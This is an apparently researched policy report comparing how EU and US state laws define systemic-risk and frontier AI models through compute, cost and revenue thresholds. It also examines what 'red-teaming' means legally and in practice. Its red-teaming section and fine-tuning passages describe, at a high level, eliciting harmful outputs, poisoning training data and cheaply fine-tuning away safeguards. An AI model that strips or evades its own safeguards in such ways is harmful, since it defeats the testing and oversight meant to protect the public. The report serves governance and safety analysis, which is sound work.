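In finance, systemic risk is the danger that one failure will spread through the whole system. The AI Act's definition similarly covers significant effects on the EU market that can spread at scale through the companies and products that depend on a model. These effects can come from the model's reach or from harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models".

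Article 51(1) classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, judged by suitable technical tools and benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission is meant to specify the tools and benchmarks in further legislation. Under Article 51(2), the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. Article 51(3) provides for changing this threshold.

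The definition depends on the capabilities of other models, unlike the presumption, which is fixed. The British government's Bletchley Park definition uses almost the same wording but does not specify which date's models set the standard. In the EU, the Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, and it expects the level of high-impact capabilities to change over time.

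The standard in Article 3(64) rises as the best models improve, but the 10^25 threshold stays fixed. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, so a new model just above the European threshold may have used less than a tenth as much compute as the largest models. The presumption still applies to it, although it may be far behind the frontier.

Because the definition is relative, a model can also stop posing systemic risk, on a literal reading, without becoming any less dangerous. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after other models overtake it, but it no longer has high-impact capabilities under Article 3(64). The Commission could still decide, based on the model's impact, that it poses systemic risk. A fixed threshold is safer in this respect, because a model that meets it still does when better models appear.

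Public discussion tends to confuse capability with compute. The Star, for instance, described models with systemic risk as having "very advanced computing capabilities". Under the Act, compute is only evidence of capability, and a provider can contest that evidence.

### Notification

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that it will meet it. Developers allocate compute well before training starts, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total training compute before the large pretraining run. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the two weeks start when the estimate is made. This avoids the timing problem in Executive Order 14110's interim test.

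The notification should give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3×10^25 FLOP, and explain how the provider arrived at it. An annex to the guidelines sets out what to count and how.

Providers who estimate that their model will stay below 10^25 operations must keep tracking the total, even after release, because the Commission treats everything the same provider does after the start of pretraining as work on one model. For example, if a developer pretrains a model with 8×10^24 operations and later uses another 3×10^24 on reinforcement learning that counts towards the total, the model reaches 1.1×10^25 and the developer has to notify the Commission, even though neither stage reached the threshold on its own.

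A model can also be in the systemic-risk class without anyone having to report it. Under Article 51(1), a model belongs to the class as soon as it matches the most advanced models, whatever its compute. But under the guidelines, notification is currently required only for crossing 10^25 operations or making a large modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities. Suppose a laboratory finds a much more efficient training method and matches the best models with 6×10^24 operations. Its model would legally carry systemic risk, and the laboratory would have all the extra duties, but on the Commission's reading it would not have to notify anyone.

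### Rebutting the presumption

A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue, with its notification, that the model poses no systemic risk, as an exception. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

The more promising argument is that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The provider should support it with benchmark results or, if training is not finished, forecasts of them. The Commission also strongly advises sending details of the architecture, data, training methods and expected use of tools. It considers how far the model's compute exceeds 10^25. A provider that trained a model today with the same compute as Llama 3.1 405B, and got similar results, would seem to have a strong case. The argument is harder to make before training, because particular abilities are hard to forecast.

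A provider may instead accept that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that they do not create systemic risk. The Commission does not consider safeguards, whether planned or already in place, when assessing this argument, because it regards them as a way to meet the duties rather than a reason for exemption. Executive Order 14110 also disregarded safeguards when defining a dual-use foundation model.

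Filing arguments does not suspend the provider's obligations. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the obligations apply from the moment the model met the condition. If it accepts them, the obligations end when it informs the provider, who must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. The Commission can still designate the model later.

### Designating a model below the threshold

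The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk when it falls below the compute threshold. It can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. By November 2026, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was the panel's chair and Nicolas Moës its vice-chair (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, compute, the types of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, and reach. The annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A widely used model could therefore attract attention even if it took little compute to train, though reaching 10,000 businesses does not by itself put a model in the systemic-risk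 class.

A provider designated on these grounds takes on its duties when the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it has new, objective and detailed reasons. A provider whose model fell under the compute presumption must contest the classification when it notifies the Commission, and has no equivalent right to ask for a reassessment later, for example because other models have since become more capable.

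The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to give the required notification. In that case the duties apply retroactively from the moment the model had high-impact capabilities, and the provider may be fined.

These powers make the European system less dependent on its compute threshold than a law that has only a threshold. But they work only if the Commission or the panel notices the model, and the efficient laboratory in the earlier example would have no duty to help them notice it.

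### The one-third rule for modified models

Companies often take an existing model and train it further, and the Act does not specify when this makes them providers themselves. The Commission considers them providers if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

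Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8×10^25 operations to train, so the one-third threshold is about 1.3×10^25. If the company continues to train all 405 billion parameters, that is roughly 5.2 trillion tokens by the 6ND approximation, a third of the 15.6 trillion Meta used. The number of parameters cancels out of the comparison, which is why the Commission chose a relative threshold. Training on the same extra text takes more operations for a larger model, so an absolute threshold would treat those who modify large models more strictly for the same work.

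Sometimes the company doing the modification cannot find out or estimate the original compute. It then uses a third of the relevant legal threshold:

| Original model | Fallback threshold for the modification |
|---|---|
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | One third of 10^25, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP |
| Other general-purpose model | One third of 10^23, or about 3.3×10^22 FLOP |

The fallback values can be much stricter than the main rule. Suppose training the original model took 9×10^24 operations, just below the level at which systemic risk is presumed. A company that knows this figure can use up to 3×10^24 operations to modify the model, while one that doesn't must stay below 3.3×10^22, about one-ninetieth as much. The original developer can spare its customers this problem by disclosing how much compute it used for training.

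If the original was an ordinary general-purpose model, a company that becomes a provider in this way need only cover the modification in its documentation, copyright policy and summary of training content. If the original carried systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties.

Few modifications come near the one-third threshold. Even the large case Heim and Koessler cite, in which fine-tuning added about 14%, would fall well short. The Commission accepts that few companies may meet the criterion now and calls it "primarily forward-looking". But compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the risk. Removing a model's safeguards can take very little training, and under the compute test the person who does it still counts as an ordinary user of someone else's model. The Commission's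 underlying principle, a significant change in systemic risk, could cover this case. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission has some room to apply the principle directly, but the guidelines give no example of this.

### What changed in 2026

The Commission had not changed the 10^25 threshold by April 2026 and appears not to have done so since. The guidelines describe the Commission as "empowered" to adjust the figure, but under Article 51(3), as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, it "shall" amend the thresholds when this is necessary for them to reflect the state of the art, for example because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. It would do so by a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that the Parliament or the Council can block.

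In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold but not work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises an internal note seen by the news service MLex. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. He expected tens of models to pass 10^25 in the following months. If the Commission raises the threshold without developing the other criteria, some of those models will fall below it, but efficient models already below it will be no easier to identify.

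The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, amended the Act, mainly to postpone and simplify the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products. It did not change the definitions of general-purpose models, high-impact capabilities and systemic risk, or Articles 51 and 52 and Annex XIII. The Commission can still change the threshold. The July 2025 guidelines seem to remain in force unrevised. However, the Commission promised to review them as technology develops, and the law firm Orrick, in *EU Commission* (2025), expected them to evolve.

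An amendment in the Omnibus makes more depend on the definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63). It makes the Commission's AI Office the exclusive supervisor of most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group, whereas the Act previously referred only to systems and models from the same provider. Suppose one subsidiary trains a speech model and another sells a dictation product based on it. If the model can also answer questions, summarise documents and write code, the AI Office will normally supervise the product. If it can only transcribe, a national authority will normally remain the supervisor, even if the model took 10^24 operations to train.

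## How did California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model?

EU law treats training compute above a fixed number of operations as evidence that a model belongs to a broader legal category. California, New York and Illinois put the number in the definition, and all three chose 10^26 operations. California did this first, in a 2024 bill called SB 1047.

### SB 1047's "covered model"

SB 1047 had "Frontier" in its title but used the term "covered model". AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces a late version of the bill as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). That version covered an AI model if its training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million. Developers had to reasonably estimate the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training. The definition did not require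 broad data or general ability, so it would have included a weather model that passed both thresholds.

The cost condition would gradually have replaced the compute condition as the bill's effective threshold, and that threshold would have risen without anyone deciding to raise it. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, $100 million bought about 1.4×10^26, so the bill would not have covered a model trained with just over 10^26. If a dollar buys twice as much computing every two years, the same sum would buy nearly 3×10^26 operations two years later and nearly 6×10^26 two years after that.

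From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have reset the compute figure every year, with the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The agency could not have changed the $100 million cost threshold, which would have risen only with inflation. Once the cost condition became the stricter one, the agency could have narrowed the definition by raising the compute figure, but lowering the figure would not have widened it.

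Amendments in June 2024 added the power to update the figure, as California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) explains. The committee thought 10^26 might prove too high, because the leading models of the time had used roughly a tenth as much compute, and better data and architectures might one day make a model of that size dangerous. It might also prove too low, because models trained with 10^26 operations might be harmless, and testing them rigorously would make little sense once others had used 10^27 or 10^29. On the cost condition, the committee wrote that the legislature might have to step in if dangerous models came to cost less than $100 million to train.

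The June version gave the power to a new Frontier Model Division, under a five-member board, and told it to target models posing the "greatest risk" of enabling critical harms. The later text gave the power to the agency and required only a "significant risk", which allows a wider definition.

SB 1047 had a separate test for fine-tuned models. As the bill stood in June, a company that used at least 3×10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model became the developer of a new covered model. Below that amount, the original developer remained responsible for the altered copy. The committee doubted that this was workable. It cited leaked figures, which it warned might be unreliable, that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI reported that its models' behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about 65 million times less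 text. A company could therefore change a model's behaviour a great deal while the original developer remained legally responsible for the result.

The late text added a minimum cost of $10 million to the fine-tuning test, presumably to protect small companies. But it also added this minimum to the definition of derivatives, the fine-tuned copies for which the original developer was responsible. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $5,000 was neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one. This looks like a drafting mistake, and it would have mattered because cheap fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards.

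### The governor's objection

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that followed, quotes his veto message. "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous", he wrote, and SB 1047 might give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether anyone was using it in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.

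Lowering the threshold would have covered smaller models but also extended those standards to more uses that are harmless. Newsom wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do, and he asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended that policymakers be able to update the numbers in a definition and, if necessary, replace the measures.

The law he signed the following year keeps the 10^26 threshold and, unlike SB 1047, leaves out specialised models of any size, so it does not answer his objection about smaller, specialised models. But it mostly requires companies to publish and report information, so covering the wrong model does less harm than it would have under SB 1047.

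### SB 53, phrase by phrase

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. The enacted text is in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

California's definition starts with "foundation model", which means an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The European Parliament proposed almost the same definition in 2023, with the additional words "at scale", but the EU later abandoned it. The Californian text does not explain how broad the data must be or how many tasks make a wide range. This vagueness matters less than it would in a law without a compute threshold, since nearly every developer able to afford 10^26 operations is building a general model. But a company that trained a very large model for chemistry or robotics could argue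 that it had not designed the model for generality.

A "frontier model" is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The definition does not depend on what the model can do, how dangerous it is or how it compares with other models. Unlike Executive Order 14110, it does not define an operation. The Act does define "catastrophic risk", broadly as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. That definition determines what developers have to assess and report, but a model does not have to pose such a risk to be a frontier model.

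The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". As in the EU, a model can therefore cross the threshold through later training, even if no single stage exceeds it. This is clearer than the executive order, which did not address later training.

A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the definition. Because intention counts, a company can qualify as soon as training starts, before the total passes 10^26.

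This wording also seems to protect companies that make small changes to other people's models. Suppose a start-up downloads a model trained with 2×10^26 operations and fine-tunes it with 10^22. The resulting model has taken more than 10^26 operations in total, but the start-up used only 10^22 of them, so on the most natural reading it is not a frontier developer. The original developer did not make the new version and may know nothing about it, so possibly nobody has to publish a report on it. SB 1047, by contrast, included provisions meant to make someone responsible for modified copies.

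A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The revenue does not have to come from AI, so a small laboratory owned by a supermarket chain could qualify. A laboratory that had raised $2 billion from investors but had only $80 million in revenue would not, however capable its model.

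Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and summaries of their risk assessments. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue would not have to publish either.

### What SB 53 lost in passage

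The July 2025 version of SB 53 defined "large developer" but not "frontier model". According to the committee's analysis, a large developer was anyone who had trained at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. The bill's duties applied to that developer's foundation models generally, including smaller ones, although the developer could exclude models that posed no material catastrophic risk if it explained how it had done so. The compute threshold therefore had to identify companies with the resources to build dangerous models, rather than the dangerous models themselves.

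The September amendments applied the threshold to individual models instead of companies. Foundation models trained with less than 10^26 operations were no longer covered, even if their developer had trained much larger ones. This probably made the law easier to apply, but whether it covered the right models now depended much more on how well compute indicates the danger of a particular model.

The July version would also have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027. The committee expected that he could replace compute with another measure, such as capabilities or money. He could not have added developers with fewer resources or those well behind the leaders. If he found that such developers posed a substantial catastrophic risk, he would have had to propose a solution to the Legislature. He therefore could not have extended the definition to a small company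 with an unusually efficient method, but he could have lowered the threshold for large companies without a new law.

The committee's September analysis attributes the amendments to the concerns of the bill's opponents. The amendments removed the Attorney General's power to change the definition, and the Department of Technology now only makes annual recommendations to the Legislature. The revenue test, which the committee had added in July at $100 million, rose to $500 million by September. The amendments also removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* finds some adaptability in the annual recommendations. But the expert group had asked for a mechanism to change the definition, and the recommendations can't change it unless the Legislature acts on them.

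### A relative word with a fixed meaning

Researchers mostly use "frontier" for the most capable models at a given time, and the Legislature did the same elsewhere in SB 53. In its findings, it called for legislation "to track the frontier of artificial intelligence research" and to spare smaller companies behind it. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the Department of Technology must also consider how to update the definition so that it applies to models at the frontier of AI development. Such updates would be unnecessary if every model trained with more than 10^26 operations were at the frontier by definition.

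The legal and technical meanings of "frontier model" already differed while the bill was before the Assembly. The committee analysing the bill listed DeepSeek's R1 among four examples of modern frontier models. R1 came out in January 2025, a month before Grok 3, which Epoch AI estimates was the first model to pass 10^26. If that estimate is right, R1 was not a frontier model under the bill.

The committee also got the unit wrong in July, when it described the threshold as 10^26 floating-point operations "per second", a rate a million times the capacity of the computing clusters in Executive Order 14110. The enacted text correctly refers to a total number of operations.

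As training runs grow, ordinary models will pass California's fixed compute threshold. The committee cited a projection that some models would take about 100 times as much compute in 2026 as in 2023, and 10,000 times as much by 2030. If the largest models of 2023 took around 10^25 operations, the largest of 2030 would take around 10^29. A model trained with a thousandth of that compute could still be a "frontier model" in California. The projection may be too high, but slower growth would only delay this. The revenue test limits the effect, since a small company with such a model would have only the basic duties, but a large company would have the full set even if its model were well behind its rivals.

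A leading model can also stay below California's compute threshold. Suppose a large company finds a better training method and matches the best models in the world with 6×10^25 operations. In the EU, the company would have to notify the Commission, because its model is well above the threshold of 10^25. In California, the model would not be a frontier model, and no official could make an exception and designate it as one. The Act encourages but does not require developers to report critical safety incidents involving such models.

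The Legislature anticipated part of this problem, acknowledging in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and need further legislation. It did not mention a leading model from a large company that falls below the threshold. The omission suggests that legislators expected the most capable models to keep using the most compute. The committee made the same assumption when it wrote that the frontier models at any given time are generally those that take the most computation to train.

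### New York's two definitions

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December, but only after legislative leaders had agreed to replace much of it. The text she signed defined covered developers by the cost of their computing, and the agreed replacement would use revenue instead, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

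The signed version of New York's RAISE Act defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). SB 1047 had used the same conditions. The Act also covered some smaller models trained on the outputs of a larger one (distillation). It defined a "large developer" as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train such models, according to a summary on JD Supra.

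Law firms describe the remaining figure, $5 million, differently. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) presents it as the minimum a large developer had to spend on a single frontier model. JD Supra's summary and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) connect it with distilled models. The second description fits MultiState's account better, because a $5 million minimum would add little if a frontier model already had to cost more than $100 million.

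The replacement, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed this version and adopted California's definitions almost word for word. It applies only to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, a copy of one of the new sections.

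Replacing cost with revenue changed which companies have the heavier duties. A start-up with $50 million in revenue that spent $150 million on a model trained with 2×10^26 operations would have been a large developer under the signed version, but is an ordinary frontier developer under the replacement. A company with $10 billion in revenue that trains a model with 1.2×10^26 operations would spend about $84 million at Heim and Koessler's price. The signed version would not have covered that model, but under the replacement it is a frontier model and the company is a large frontier developer.

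As computing gets cheaper, a fixed training-cost threshold covers fewer models of a given size, but a revenue threshold with no adjustment for inflation covers more companies as the industry grows. Revenue is probably a better guide to whether a company can afford a compliance department, while training cost is a better guide to what it has built.

### Illinois and the common definition

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state law of its kind and the first to require annual independent audits of large developers. The Act's thresholds match those of California and New York, and it takes effect on the same day as New York's law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

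The table compares the main versions but leaves out the tests for fine-tuned and distilled models. Where it lists both compute and cost, a model had to meet both.

| Law | Training compute | Cost of that compute | Revenue of a "large" developer | Who may change the definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, late text (vetoed) | Over 10^26 | Over $100 million | No test | State agency, for compute only, with the board's approval; otherwise the legislature |
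| California, SB 53 | Over 10^26 | No test | Over $500 million | Legislature, on yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
| New York, RAISE as first signed | Over 10^26 | Over $100 million | No test | Legislature |
| New York, RAISE as amended | Over 10^26 | No test | Over $500 million | Legislature; a state office may recommend updates from 2028 |
| Illinois | Over 10^26 | No test | Over $500 million | Legislature; a state agency may recommend updates from 2029 |

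New York's amended Act also has a section on rulemaking. Regulations can fill in details, but they normally cannot override a number in a statute.

Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier developer as a person who "trains, or initiates the training of, a frontier model" using enough computing power to meet the definition. It omits California's phrase about the power a person "intends to use", a small difference that could matter before training is finished. A company that has completed 10^25 operations of a planned 3×10^26 is clearly a frontier developer in California. In Illinois, it could argue that the unfinished model is not yet a frontier model, because a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A court might well reject this argument, since the words about initiating training would then mean very little.

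The New York and Illinois Acts also share a drafting slip. Both require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with the state and penalise anyone who operates a "large frontier model" without one, but neither defines that term. The legislatures presumably meant any frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer, but the term could also suggest a size threshold above 10^26 that neither Act specifies.

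American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that lawmakers are right to start with mandatory disclosure because detailed rules could not keep pace with the technology. The duties in these laws fit that argument because each company writes its own safety framework and can revise it every year, but the definition of a frontier model does not fit it, since only the legislature can change it. The definition matters most in Illinois, where a large developer must pay for an independent audit every year from 2028, but an equally capable model trained with slightly less than 10^26 operations does not trigger that requirement.

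## What does "red-teaming" mean in law, and what does it mean in practice?

Laws that cover frontier models often require developers to test them by "red-teaming". Unlike a compute threshold, the term contains no number that could go out of date, but people use it for very different activities, from an afternoon of typing questions into a chatbot to months of work by weapons specialists.

### How the term widened

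*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea of red-teaming back hundreds of years to military and religious settings. By the 1960s, the US military was using "red team" for people who modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union and "blue team" for those who represented the United States.

Computer security adopted the term for an exercise in which an independent team plays an attacker against a whole organisation, usually with an agreed goal, such as reaching the payroll records, and rules about what it must leave alone. A penetration test is narrower, with specialists looking for weaknesses in a particular computer system. Feffer and colleagues also cite an older warning that red-teaming "is not an audit", because treating it as one may lead people to share less about possible weaknesses. A law that requires or rewards red-teaming makes it more like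 an audit.

AI researchers kept the term "red-teaming" but mostly changed the target from an organisation to a model's outputs. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues had crowdworkers try to get harmful replies from language models, and released a data set of 38,961 attempts. That year, Perez and colleagues automated the process by using one language model to write test prompts and a second program to flag offensive replies. Developers also began to bring in specialists. Anthropic's tests of Claude 2, for instance, covered national security risks. Such specialists may spend much of their time measuring what a model can do rather than acting as attackers.

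By October 2023, the term "red-teaming" covered any programme that lets users see which prompts produce bad outputs, according to Axios' *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves out* (2023).

### Executive Order 14110's definition

The White House's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines AI red-teaming as a "structured testing effort" meant to uncover an AI system's flaws and weak points. It says this testing is "often" done in a controlled environment and with the developers, and "most often" by dedicated red teams using adversarial methods. Because these additions only describe usual practice, a structured test that looks for flaws meets the definition even if nobody plays an adversary and the people who built the system run it.

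The Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that traditional definitions of red-teaming centre on imitating attacks on an organisation's security, while the order's definition is not limited to security. The order's examples of flaws include discriminatory outputs, undesirable behaviour and "limitations". A company that tested a model on a fixed list of arithmetic questions to find its errors could plausibly have called this AI red-teaming.

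The order was also inconsistent about what to test. The definition refers to an AI system, meaning any software or hardware that runs at least partly on AI. But the reporting duty concerned the results of a model's "performance" in red-team testing, and a model is only one component of a system. A chatbot whose filters block dangerous answers may pass a test that the model alone would fail. "Performance" also suggests a score, which a search for flaws does not naturally produce, because a long list of flaws may mean either that the model is bad or that the testers were good.

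The order gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, 270 days to write guidelines on red-teaming. Until then, companies had to report the results of "any" red-teaming they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The order described these dangers fairly precisely but left the testing to the company. Read literally, it required no results on a subject the company had not red-teamed.

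NIST's online glossary still includes part of the order's definition, though the order is no longer in force. Its entry for *artificial intelligence red-teaming* repeats the definition's first sentence but omits the second, the only one that mentions red teams and adversarial methods.

### State laws

Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) relied on NIST for the meaning of "red teaming". The bill dealt with discrimination by AI systems in important decisions such as hiring. A company had a defence if it could prove that it had found and cured a violation through "adversarial testing or red teaming", as NIST defines or uses those terms, and that it complied with a recognised framework for managing AI risks.

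NIST has both a security definition of red-teaming and the broader AI one, and the Colorado law did not specify which one applied. The broader one makes more sense, since a simulated break-in would reveal little about discrimination. The choice would rarely have mattered, because a company could just as well rely on user feedback it had encouraged or on an internal review. One advantage of the cross-reference was that NIST could presumably have revised the meaning without a new state law.

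Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the Colorado AI Act on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The new text, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), mentions neither red-teaming nor adversarial testing. It also drops the affirmative defences, as Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* confirms, so companies will no longer get any legal credit for finding a violation by testing. Instead, until 2030, the attorney general must normally give a company 60 days to cure a violation before suing, however the violation came to light.

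The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since 1 January 2026 according to Digital Policy Alert, still provides a testing defence. A court may not hold a defendant liable if the defendant discovers a violation through "testing, including adversarial testing or red-team testing". The Act defines neither kind of testing, but a definition would change little, because the word "including" lets the defence cover any other kind of testing.

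Unlike Colorado's 2024 law, the Texas defence does not mention curing the violation. On a literal reading, a company could find a fault by testing, leave it in place and still escape liability. A court might resist that reading, especially as a separate section gives companies 60 days to cure a violation after the attorney general notifies them. The defence also fits poorly with the Act's prohibitions, because most of them apply only to someone who intends a harmful result, such as unlawful discrimination, and a company should seldom need red-teaming to know what it intends.

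California's SB 53 does not define red-teaming. It requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk, including how they use outside assessors, but it largely lets developers choose the tests. In practice, some developers may use European rules to fill this gap. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample document for developers, draws mainly on the EU's Code of Practice and secondarily on SB 53.

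### "Adversarial testing" in the EU

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing" to identify and reduce systemic risks. The article does not define what makes a test adversarial. Its requirements for standardised protocols and adversarial testing can also conflict, because standard protocols make results comparable, but a good adversary tries things the protocol's designers did not think of. Recital 114 allows the testing to be internal or independent and external, "as appropriate".

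The Code of Practice of July 2025, which the European Commission presents as a way for providers to demonstrate compliance with the Act, gives the details. Its safety chapter (European Commission, 2025) has no glossary entry for red-teaming and uses the word in two senses. The part on evaluating models lists red-teaming as one example of a suitable method, alongside benchmarks, simulations and "human uplift studies", which measure how much a model helps people do something. The part on security requires companies to use "frequent red-teaming" to check who can get into their networks and buildings, which is close to the traditional sense. A company could therefore have a red team for one purpose and not the other.

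The Code specifies the conditions for testing in more detail than the method. Evaluations must be reproducible, and their results must hold outside the test environment. The testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it. They must also test safeguards under adversarial pressure. An afternoon of improvised questions could count as red-teaming in the ordinary sense but would hardly meet these requirements by itself.

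The table sets three legal texts beside the cases that Feffer and colleagues examined.

| | Executive Order 14110 | EU Code of Practice | Texas | Six cases in Feffer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Usually a dedicated red team | Qualified internal teams and, with exceptions, outside evaluators | Not specified | Chosen experts, crowdworkers or language models |
| Independence | Not required | Outside evaluators must not depend on the provider financially, operationally or through its management | Not specified | Varied |
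| What they test | An AI system, though the reporting duty refers to a model | A model, in conditions that match its expected use | An AI system | Models, sometimes without safeguards |
| How long | Not specified | At least 20 business days for most risks and methods | Not specified | From 30 to 50 minutes per task up to 6 or 7 months |
| What counts as a pass | Not specified | The provider's own criteria for acceptable risk | No pass mark; finding a violation gives a defence | No common standard |

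### What testers do

Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University studied six red-teaming exercises: one each on Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4 and DeepMind's Gopher, two on versions of Anthropic's Claude, and a public event at the DEF CON hacker conference. They relied on public reports, so these exercises may not be typical of what companies do in private.

The time testers had affected what they found. Some crowdworkers returned repeatedly to the same kind of harm because it was easy to provoke. Experts generally had more time and sometimes worked with versions of a model that had no safeguards, but whoever chose the experts also influenced which risks they examined. Readers can therefore learn little about, for instance, biological weapons from a report that a company "red-teamed" its model unless the report also describes the team and its instructions.

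Every exercise uncovered harmful behaviour, and none led the developer to withhold the model, but developers did propose or make changes to reduce the harm. In each case, the red team found problems that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Published accounts often gave too little detail to show whether the changes worked. Only half of the cases included public examples of the harmful behaviour, and none fully reported the cost.

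The researchers also reviewed 104 papers on red-teaming and closely related work. Of these, 69 covered only risks whose definition or seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech. Another 19 covered only risks that are unacceptable in any setting, such as leaks of private data. The assumed adversary also differed between papers. In some it was a person who can only type prompts, and in others it was someone who can tamper with the training data. A model might withstand the first adversary and fail completely against the second, and both results would be reported as red-teaming.

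Studies from 2025 suggest that practice had not converged. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports interviews with red-teamers. Those at outsourcing firms described the work as simulating an adversary to detect technical risks, while those at technology companies described it as a more interpretive job, judging a system's responses and human factors. One interviewee's team worked from a set list of keywords and kept its discussions to that list. This approach is structured, so it would probably satisfy the order's definition, but it leaves little room to discover a harm that isn't already on the list.

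*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues for returning to something like the original meaning. It recommends that teams examine how an organisation develops a product, what incentives the product creates and where people will use it, instead of collecting clever ways to make a model misbehave. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), which proposes testing by the public, finds that the field "lacks a coherent theoretical foundation", although practitioners broadly aim to cover every kind of harm a system might cause. Testers cannot cover every harm, so a test that finds no problems is informative only if they also publish what they tried and what they left out.

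### Who is independent enough?

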